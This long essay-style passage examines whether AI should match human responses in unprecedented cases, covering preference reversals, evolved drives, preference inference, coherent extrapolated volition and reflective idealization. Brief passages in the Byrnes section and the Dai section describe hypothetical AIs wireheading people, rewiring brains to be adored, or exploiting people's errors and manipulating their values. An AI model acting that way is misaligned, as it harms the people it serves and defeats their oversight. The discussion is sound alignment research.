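The two bets pay almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Many people choose the safe bet when offered the pair, but they often put a higher price on the long shot when they price each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

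This pattern is called a preference reversal. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but says the safe bet is worth $3.80 to her and the long shot is worth $6. No fixed ranking of the two bets fits both her preference and her valuations. If she acts on all three statements, she will pay $6 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and then sell the safe bet for $3.80, which leaves her with no bet and $2.20 less than she started with.

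Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but they observed it too, even when participants had money at stake. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, so people give the $16 prize more weight than they do when they choose between the bets.

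Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of looking up preferences they already have. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, whereas other umpires might say that they call pitches as they are, or as they see them. On this view, a person asked to rank two unfamiliar things often has no ranking until they give one.

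The woman did have settled dispositions all along, one to choose the safe bet and another to put a higher price on the long shot, which is why Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict the reversals. In the formula for humanlike generalization, the human response H is definite once the elicitation conditions *c* specify whether people choose or name a price. But if choosing and pricing gave opposite rankings of two unfamiliar projects, an AI that had to divide a budget between them could not just ask which one people prefer. It would need a reason to trust one method over the other, and neither set of answers provides one.

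Construction probably matters less for familiar things. Someone who buys coffee every morning has little to work out when asked to choose between coffee and tea. The argument for humanlike AI concerns unprecedented cases, where people have had no such practice.

### Responses that an event creates

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, distinguishes two ways an experience can change a person. It may teach people something that they could not have learned otherwise, as when they first taste a durian. It may also change what they care about most, as having a child often does. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say that they love it and would never go back, but you cannot imagine what it is like, and their approval may be a result of the change. Paul argues that people therefore can't make such choices rationally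 in the usual way, by imagining how much they would value each outcome.

One reply is that people could rely on evidence about others, such as surveys of parents. Paul objects that an average does not show what parenthood would be like for a particular person. This objection is weaker for an AI meant to match a whole population, because it needs only the average or the spread of responses. But surveys require people who have already had the experience, so they can't help the first people to undergo a new one. Even complete information would leave a choice between the values people have before the experience and those they acquire from it. If people would refuse to become vampires and vampires would refuse to change back, there are two clear responses, though the second may not count as human.

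Moral opinion may change in a similar way after a technology arrives. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans reportedly thought in vitro fertilization went against God's will. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978, and in a Gallup poll soon afterwards about 60 percent of Americans approved of the procedure. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup it was morally acceptable.

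These polls asked different questions, and many of the adults of 1969 had died by 2024. The polls also can't show why opinion changed. Some people may have misjudged how they would feel about a healthy baby born this way, in which case their later approval was a response they were already disposed to give. Others may have acquired new values, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the technology. If people had only mispredicted their reactions, an AI deciding in 1970 whether to support the research could in principle have worked out their later response from what they were already like. If their values were going to change, the AI would have had to decide whether to match the people of 1970 or those of 2024.

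Familiarity does not always lead to agreement either. In the same 2024 poll, 49 percent of Americans considered it morally acceptable to destroy embryos created through in vitro fertilization, and 43 percent considered it wrong.

### Where answers hold steady

Defenders of a human standard can reply that these cases are hard or contrived, and that many judgments hardly depend on when or how people are asked. The evidence for this is good, particularly for groups. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared answers to 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once, and found no significant change on 58 percent of them.

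Individuals can be much less steady than these totals suggest. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some abstract issues, many changed sides almost as if at random, but the overall percentages moved little because the changes cancelled out. A model could match the spread of answers on such an issue even if most individuals had no settled opinion to match.

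Comparisons between cases can also be more stable than judgments about one case. In a 2020 study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In every country, people approved more of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person than of pushing someone into its path to save the five. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers judged diverting the trolley differently depending on which case they had read first. An AI could therefore be fairly confident that people find pushing worse than diverting, but much less confident about whether they would call diverting permissible.

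People can also predict their own reactions quite well when they have had similar experiences before. In *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, people forecast how they would feel while studying. They did not generally guess too high or too low, and the correlation between expected and actual positive feelings was 0.72. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people who offered to divide something with another person correctly expected to be pleased if the other accepted and displeased if not, but they overestimated both feelings by about half a point on the rating scale.

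The evidence therefore best supports the reply for familiar situations, comparisons between clearly different acts, and the overall distribution of opinion. It is much weaker evidence that each person already has an answer about deleting a copied mind.

### What has to be stated

The question "what would people do about the copy?" has no definite answer until someone specifies whether people are predicting their own conduct, judging an act, or actually deciding whether to delete the copy, and what they lose by deleting or keeping it. The question must also specify what people are told about the copy. People who are told that it is a large file may respond differently from people who are told that it remembers its childhood, and their responses may change again if they suspect that the situation is a test.

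The form of the answer also matters, because most people might vote to keep the copy yet offer less money to preserve it than they would pay to preserve an old photograph. One also has to specify what has just happened and who else is present, since someone who deleted a copy yesterday may want to spare this one, and an official in the room may make refusal harder. The question should also specify when it is being asked, because people who have worked beside copied minds for twenty years may not share the values of people who have only read about them.

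Once all this is fixed, the share of people who would delete the copy may be definite, even if some individuals could decide either way. A computer model might forecast that share better than people can. But if people who live beside copies would refuse to delete them and people today would agree to, even a perfect forecast of both groups would not determine which one the AI should follow. Adding time for reflection as a further condition might bring the two groups closer together or drive them further apart.

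## Evolved drives in modern environments

When people respond to something unprecedented, they rely partly on hunger, fear, sexual desire, sympathy and other drives that evolved long before it existed. These drives generally helped people survive and have children in the environments where they evolved. In a new environment they can fail to do so, and people sometimes regret what they did. An AI that matched people's responses would also copy the ones they regret. Anyone who wants to exclude those has to say which responses are mistakes.

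### Gull chicks, snack foods and contraception

A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. Around 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. The chick reacts to a few features, such as redness, contrast and a narrow shape, which are enough to find a bill as long as nothing else near the nest has them.

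Some modern foods may affect people in a similar way. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported on 20 adults who had lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The meals offered contained the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, even though they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

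A Japanese trial published in 2024 had only nine participants, all overweight men, but found an even larger difference of about 800 calories a day. In a British trial published in 2025, 55 participants spent eight weeks on each diet, and both diets followed national guidelines for healthy eating. They lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. So processing alone doesn't make people gain weight, and researchers still disagree about which features of the food matter most. Hall's 20 volunteers had the same appetites throughout, so a human standard for how much people want to eat has to specify which foods are available.

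Contraception separates the sex drive from its evolutionary function more completely. Among the Hutterites, a North American religious community that rejected birth control, married women in the mid-twentieth century had more than ten children on average. In 2019, according to the United Nations, about 922 million women of reproductive age or their partners were using contraception. Women worldwide now have just over two children on average, down from about five in the 1960s. Contraception is only part of the reason, since people also want smaller families than their grandparents did, but it lets them have the families they want without giving up sex.

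Contraception is a much more serious malfunction than overeating if the measure is reproduction, but people judge the two differently. In a US government survey from 2013 to 2016, 49 percent of adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year, so many people evidently consider their own eating a problem. Few couples who use contraception think that their sexual desire has misfired. An AI that corrected human behaviour according to what each drive evolved for would take away contraceptives as well as snacks. The evolutionary function of a drive therefore doesn't tell us which human responses are errors.

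### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to support their argument that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, and people ended up wanting ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could easily have predicted these desires from the training, and that an AI's desires will be just as hard to predict. Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives could be safe without being especially humanlike.

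If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about people, human values are an accident of training, and people's next responses may be as hard to foresee as the invention of sucralose was. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to any descendants of ours whom culture or selection has changed. He considers human desires quite pliable and expects them to keep changing quickly even without AI. If they do, a definition of humanlike generalization must specify when the reference population lived as well as where.

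Human desires may also be more predictable than the book suggests. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that a limited creature needs internal detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food. These detectors can check only a few features, and only as precisely as the environment they evolved in required. They should therefore also respond to new things that share those features, as Tinbergen's chicks did. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, accepts this for ice cream but doubts that it would have helped anyone predict poetry, chess or monasticism.

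Both are probably right. An observer who knew that early humans liked ripe fruit could have guessed that their descendants would like sweets, but could hardly have guessed that some would give up sex and property for a life of prayer. Similarly, an AI might be able to predict which future products people will find hard to resist long before it can predict what they will consider worth devoting their lives to.

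Other critics, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, consider evolution a poor analogy for training. Natural selection shaped human desires only indirectly, by selecting genomes that build brains, which then learn from their own rewards over a lifetime. On this view, an AI's training is better compared to one person's experience. Ancestral people never encountered ice cream, but a modern child tastes it, finds it rewarding and wants more. The child is learning from a new experience in the ordinary way, so the example does not show a trained goal generalizing badly to an unfamiliar setting.

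Pope's objection weakens the case for expecting strange goals in AI, but it makes the human standard harder to apply in advance. If he is right, a hunter-gatherer who had never tasted ice cream had no desire for it, only a reward system that would produce the desire after a few spoonfuls. Someone deciding whether to introduce ice cream could have predicted this desire, but there was no existing desire to guide the decision. The same would be true of any pleasure people have not yet tried.

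### Human values outside their usual range

A trained system can fail on inputs unlike its training data, a problem AI researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that human values probably have both weaknesses, and that AI could expose them in two ways researchers had neglected.

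An AI could cause harm by accident while sincerely trying to help. It might give people new powers so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, and their values might then give "essentially random answers". It might invent entertainments that some part of human motivation can't resist. Even an AI trying only to learn what people want could end up searching for whatever fools them. Suppose a person scores 1,000 unfamiliar proposals that she would rate as equally good if she fully understood them. If her first scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 32 points too high on average. An AI that carried out the top-scoring proposal would have chosen it only because of her error.

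The other problem is that people could deliberately use AI systems to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage, because they can easily measure whether a target has adopted the new values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the person from learning from others.

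Some researchers replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can protect themselves by reasoning explicitly and noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. Quick moral reactions might be badly wrong in a very unfamiliar world, but explicit reasoning has already worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. A person who feels that an argument must be wrong but can't find the flaw may decide to wait before acting on it.

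Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other in this way, but pointed out that they often fail together, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Either can also be so confident that it overrides the other. Noticing a conflict between them also doesn't settle what to do about it. A person who correctly recognizes that her values give no clear answer has responded sensibly, but an AI held to the human standard would then have only her hesitation to match.

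Another reply was that values may not be able to fail at all. A classifier that labels a cat as a toaster is wrong because the picture shows a cat, but if human values are themselves the standard, there seems to be nothing for them to be wrong about. Dai answered that people's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and that it doesn't seem right to treat whatever they produce outside that range as what people really value.

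This disagreement affects the choice of target. If the standard is purely descriptive, the objector is right, because whatever people would do in the strange situation is by definition the human response. Dai's worry requires a second standard, by which people can judge some of their own responses to be failures. Most people seem to have one, at least for cases like addiction. But Dai admitted having no formal account of where sensible responses end, and an AI would need to know this to tell which responses to ignore.

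### Copying the drives instead of the behaviour

A developer could try giving an AI the drives that produce human responses, to avoid having to predict those responses. The AI might then respond to new situations in humanlike ways because it has the same drives. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has explored this idea for a hypothetical AI that learns much as the human brain does and whose programmers can choose what it finds rewarding.

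Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, focuses on two drives. One makes people feel good when they think someone they like is happy, and bad when they think that person is suffering. The other makes them feel good when someone they like thinks well of them, and Byrnes believes it also leads to pride, honesty and respect for social norms. He would leave out spite and the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain.

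Byrnes warns that human drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI, because they have always operated in people who grew up in a human body and culture, at human speed. A powerful AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. One that wanted admiration might alter people's brains so that they adored it. Their adoration would trigger the AI's drive more strongly than anything in the environment where the drive evolved, as the red rod did for Tinbergen's chicks.

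Human drives may also depend on a rough balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far cleverer than everyone around it might never have reason to imagine getting caught. But Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and hardly worries about annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares mainly about being an honest person. He thinks pride in being honest could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's designers set up its drives correctly.

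Even a perfect copy of human sympathy would not settle whom the AI should sympathize with. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, gait, speech and gentle touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but the results for cases in between vary between people and cultures. Some people care about the feelings of flies, while others think of bees as little machines until a friend or a blog post changes their minds. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, adults in the Near East generally felt that realistic statues were alive, which would help explain why they fed and dressed the statues.

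If Byrnes is right about the detectors, sympathy for a computer copy of someone's mind could depend on whether the copy has a face on the screen and speaks in a familiar voice. The same copy might evoke no sympathy if people saw it only as a stored file. People could still work out that the two are equally able to suffer, if they are, but this argument would move some people and not others, so there would be no single human reaction for an AI with the same drives to reproduce.

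An earlier essay by Byrnes (2025), *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, explains why people may not notice this difficulty. When someone asks whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing", she imagines it from several angles, checks how she feels about it, and says yes if it seems good to her. The concept therefore always seems to extend correctly to new cases, because she uses the same reactions to extend it and to judge the result. An AI that had learned the concept but lacked her drives could extend it in ways she would find appalling.

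In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter argues that culture and reasoning shape moral judgment more than innate drives do. The commenter says that almost nobody objected to slavery until the eighteenth century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. The slaves themselves presumably objected, so "almost nobody" depends on whose views are counted. But the example shows that people who are capable of sympathy can live next to great suffering and feel little about it.

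Byrnes worries that permanently fixing an AI's values would rule out the kind of moral progress that ended legal slavery, but that if its values develop as human values do, its designers can't predict where those values will end up. He leans towards letting them develop, partly because humanity already lives with that risk.

### The cake and four explanations of it

An AI could keep the human standard and leave out the errors, but it would need a way to tell a lapse from a choice. It would observe what people do, infer what they were trying to achieve, and pursue that without their lapses. For example, it would help the dieter eat less and not interfere with the couple's use of contraception.

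One possible test of a value is its origin. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that AI alignment has to take account of evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. Someone might use such an argument against the habit of caring less about foreigners than about neighbours. But natural selection presumably also shaped parents' love for their children, which hardly anyone wants to remove. A debunker therefore needs a further reason to reject the habit while keeping parental love.

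Perhaps an AI could find the errors by studying behaviour closely enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it could not. (This is the same Armstrong who now argues for humanlike generalization.) They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. They suppose that the policy comes from a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if

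*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer can see only π, and many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce it. If Anna, who is on a diet, eats a slice of cake at a party, at least four explanations fit her behavior.

| Anna's planner | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | What an AI serving her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Bring her more cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cake away from her |
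| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Mostly rational, but weak when offered sweets | 0 | 1 | Help her to decline |

Many people would choose the last explanation. The second, that Anna always does what she least wants, gives the same advice about cake but is absurd as an account of her life. It implies that she would love to leave her hand on a hot stove and that she hates drinking when she is thirsty, so an AI that accepted it would keep water away from her.

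The anti-rational explanation is always available. For any planner *p*, one can define an opposite planner, −*p*, that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Giving this planner the opposite reward cancels the change:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The two pairs therefore predict the same behaviour in every situation, although what Anna wants most under one is what she wants least under the other.

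Asking her doesn't help. If Anna says the next morning that she wishes she had refused the cake, that is one more piece of behaviour that each planner can account for. The rational Anna says it because she enjoys sounding disciplined, the anti-rational Anna says it because it is the thing she least wants to say, and the indifferent Anna says it with no preference either way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict everything she would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't teach it anything.

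An earlier theorem implies that however an AI acts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Every reward function fits Anna's behaviour when paired with some planner, so an AI that only observes her can't rule out that reward function, or a loss that large.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This is partly why they prefer "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this method favours the wrong explanations of Anna.

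Any correct pair of planner and reward has to reproduce all of Anna's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The silly explanations come close to this minimum. The indifferent planner consists of the program for her behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The rational one uses the same program plus a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The sensible explanation has to contain more, because it also specifies which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is.

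Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program for Anna's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent explanation might take 1,000,100 bits. A sensible explanation that needed 10,000 bits to describe her mistakes would take 1,010,000 bits, and its anti-rational opposite perhaps 1,010,020. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. The indifferent explanation would then start out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times more probable than the sensible one, and no observation could change this ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

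Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the silly explanations are close to the simplest possible and every explanation is about as simple as its opposite. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer. One of their arguments is that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include such differences.

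One critic has replied that the shortest program for human behaviour might work by representing what people want and how they pursue it, as the brain perhaps does. The sensible explanation would then add almost nothing to the program's length. This is possible, but nobody has written the program to check. The critic adds that a search for simple theories is unlikely to settle on one that reverses everything twice. But choosing the opposite explanation would mean hiding Anna's water, and a twenty-bit preference for the sensible one is an uncomfortably small margin against that mistake.

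Looking inside the person might reveal more about their goals. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one rare hand can beat, and she matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the rare hand. Her goals in the two cases are opposite. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named parts, a reader could see whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would first have to work out what its parts represent.

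### Assumptions that break the tie

People do manage to understand one another. Guests at the party who saw Anna glance guiltily at the cake would probably agree about what had happened. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

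An AI might assume, for instance, that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the explanation that Anna is anti-rational, so the AI would not take away her water. It might also assume that when people are calm and have no reason to pretend, their regrets tend to identify their mistakes. This favours the explanation that she gave in to temptation. Both assumptions are plausible, and together they narrow down the explanations in a way that no amount of extra observation could.

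Another proposal is to teach an AI the concept of wanting through examples. A new factory worker can learn what "flooping" means by watching a colleague point out each time a machine does it, even though neither could define the word. Similarly, an AI could learn from people's labels which actions show what someone wants and which are slips. This seems workable for ordinary cases, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels supply the normative assumptions. However, the AI's idea of a mistake then depends on who did the labelling.

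People agree about some mistakes much more than others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people's answers violate a standard rule of rational decision-making. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Question order can also affect how people describe their own values. Even Anna's eating the cake may not have been a mistake, because in a family where refusing a host's food is an insult, she may have weighed her diet against good manners and done what she wanted.

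A descriptive standard avoids these problems. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of what Anna would do, so an AI that only had to act like her could eat the cake without working out why she would. The problems arise when the AI is supposed to improve on her. Smith, who forgets to carry and thinks that 19 + 19 is 28, could find his mistake by counting out two piles of 19 stones, but Anna has no comparable way to check whether eating the cake was a mistake. To call it one, she has to let one of her responses overrule another, usually by trusting what she thinks after reflection over what she wanted at the party. That is also a normative assumption, and it can guide an AI only if her reflection reaches a definite answer.

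## What people would conclude after reflection

An AI that wanted to help Anna could ask what she would conclude about the cake if she knew the relevant facts and had thought it through. Some proposals for safe AI use this kind of idealized standard because actual human preferences can be a poor guide. Dale and Saad write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

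Idealization works best when someone has a fact wrong. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy Doggo to be happy but doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot without feelings. An AI that matched Alfred's present behaviour would take the robot to the park, while one that matched what he would do if he knew the truth would not. Few people would hesitate to choose the second AI.

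But Anna may know everything about the cake and still be torn between her diet and her host's feelings. More facts may not help her, so reflection also has to include settling conflicts between things she cares about.

### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how reflection works. Nelson Goodman, who invented the grue puzzle, described the method in the 1950s for rules of reasoning. John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

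A person begins with judgments about particular cases and looks for a principle that explains them. Suppose a woman thinks it is wrong to lie on a tax form and wrong for a doctor to lie to a patient, and she concludes that lying is always wrong. She then considers a case where a murderer asks her where his intended victim is hiding. She is more confident that she may lie to him than that her principle is right, so she changes the principle to allow lies that prevent serious harm.

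The amended principle also allows a doctor to lie to a patient whom the truth would seriously harm, which she had thought wrong. She could change her mind about the doctor or narrow the exception to cover only lies told to people who are planning the harm. She continues until her principles and judgments no longer conflict. The method requires her to remove each conflict, but she decides whether to revise the principle or the judgment.

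Rawls doubted that anyone could ever fully reach this state. He also set aside the question of whether different people would reach the same principles, and assumed they would either roughly agree or divide along a few main lines. That assumption was enough for his purposes, but deciding how an AI should act requires knowing which would happen.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity as a whole would conclude after reflection, and act on it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that the task is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species".

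His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. To extrapolate a volition, the AI would work out what people would want under four changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he had looked inside the boxes.
- They think faster. Someone building an elaborate device of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler one.
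- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred says he must kill Steve to protect others, but he really hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan.
- They have grown up further together, so that they have influenced and argued with one another.

The AI would then act only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also names three problems. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

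Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecakes enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, he thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not pressing people to fill their lives with them.

The proposal allows for disagreement among humanity. The AI is supposed to stop safely if the extrapolation is too chaotic. Yudkowsky accepts that enough spread would defeat the idea, because nobody could speak of what humanity wanted. He also allows that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion. This doesn't trouble him much as long as life at the end point is good. But if several end points are equally legitimate, "what humanity would want" does not name a single target.

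Even adding knowledge may change what people want, as well as correct their mistakes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a computer simulation would eventually die out. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough computer science, he might come to want different things, rather than just see better how to get what he already wanted. Yudkowsky also uses a hunter-gatherer, Fred, as an example, and concedes that if Fred studied long enough to design an AI, different possible versions of him would probably design different AIs.

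### Human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith treats reflection of this kind as a form of out-of-distribution generalization. People's intuitions and practices cover a limited range of cases, which serve as something like training data. Philosophers work out how concepts such as knowledge or honesty apply outside that range. Sometimes reflection also changes judgments about familiar cases, as when a person who has always eaten meat decides that eating it is wrong.

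Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems to face many such questions. The systems will have information and abilities that no human has had, and they will help change the world in which people apply their concepts. They won't always be able to ask a person what to do, because some cases will be too complicated for people to understand and others will leave no time to ask.

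His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may answer differently because they have different values or because they extend the same values differently. Suppose two people agree that pain is bad and that a pig's pain matters less than a person's. One takes this to mean that a pig's pain counts a tenth as much, and the other that it counts only when no human interest is at stake. If an experiment hurts 300 pigs to spare 20 people the same amount of pain each, the first person treats the pigs' pain as equal to that of 30 people and forbids the experiment, while the second allows it.

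Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the pigs. People may still care that an AI extends it their way, simply because it is theirs. They may not know what their way is, and it may be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology, so he asks for "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. Alien species might well arrive at our methods for predicting whether a new technology is safe, because such predictions can turn out to be false. Ethics provides no such feedback, so teaching it to an AI may be more like raising the AI in a culture than teaching it chemistry.

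If the right method of reflection depends on accidents of human psychology, it may also depend on accidents that differ from one human to another. Carlsmith accepts this and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar "but aligned to whom?" He takes no position on either, except to assume that the answer is a human or a set of humans. Asking for reflective responses therefore does nothing to settle which people make up the reference population.

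Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy by default, but thinks it will be harder to make sure that they actually do it. He suggests training them on good examples of people extending a concept, improving people's ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning, and letting AIs reflect in a safely contained setting to see what they conclude. These methods could help an AI learn a way of reflecting that people share. But if people reflect in different ways, whoever chooses the examples also chooses which of those ways the AI is taught.

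Carlsmith does not think safety requires an AI to get all of philosophy right. Killing everyone and lying about one's motives are bad on almost any way of extending human values, and an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter. The stakes may also shrink as a case becomes stranger. Someone who values life has little reason to worry about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer counts as alive. His main exception is manipulation, where people care a great deal about a distinction they understand poorly. The pigs seem to be another exception, since an experiment hurts them just as much whether or not people agree about it.

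### Which version of you

What people would conclude after reflection depends on what counts as reflection. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if they would value it after a suitable process of idealization. A blow to the head or brainwashing would also change what someone values, so the view needs a way to exclude them. This is easy for factual questions, because we can judge a process by whether it gets the facts right, as when the ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right. But on this view of value, the right answer is whatever the process produces, so there is no independent answer to check the process against.

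A natural suggestion is to give the person full information, but the philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the relevant information at once. To compare possible lives, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives can only be experienced that way by someone who doesn't know the others. Someone who remembers living in a modern city can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does. If the person instead lived each life in turn, forgot it, and recovered all the memories at the end, the memories would belong to someone with a single outlook, who might no longer appreciate what made each life good to the person living it. Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see an ordinary human life as we see severe brain damage, and wish its ordinary self dead.

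Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines that work like mirrors. He can't explain the appeal to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something that ordinary Joe can't, or he may have turned into an alien whose opinion no longer matters. Carlsmith can't find a fact that would settle which is true.

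People's actual attitudes may not settle which process of reflection to use, because people may be torn between processes just as they are torn about the cake. They may also choose badly, for example by picking a process that shields them from unwelcome facts. Relying on their idealized attitudes instead is circular, because idealizing them already requires choosing a process. It is also not enough that people approve of the process afterwards, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing.

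Carlsmith concludes that a person eventually has to decide which of these possible selves to trust, because there may be nothing left to discover. If so, the result of reflection would depend more on the person's choice than on any fact they could find out.

### The same arguments in a different order

Even a person who has settled on a method may reach different conclusions depending on which arguments come first. This is called path dependence. Suppose Maria finds three claims plausible:

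- Painful experiments on human beings without their consent are always wrong.
- How one may treat a creature depends on its mental abilities, whatever its species.
- Painful experiments on pigs are acceptable if they lead to treatments that save lives.

She can't keep all three claims, because some human beings, such as newborn babies, have no greater mental abilities than a pig. She is certain of the first claim and rates each of the other two 6 out of 10 for plausibility. Suppose also that a claim gains a point once she accepts it, because she starts to rely on it elsewhere.

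If Maria considers the claim about mental abilities first, it rises to 7. The conflicting claim about pigs is only at 6, so she rejects it and opposes the experiments. If she considers the claim about pigs first, it rises to 7, and she rejects the claim about mental abilities and approves of the experiments. Going back over the arguments doesn't change her mind in either case, since her views are now consistent and the rejected claim is still the weaker one. The same person can therefore reach two different equilibria from the same arguments, depending on which claim she considers first.

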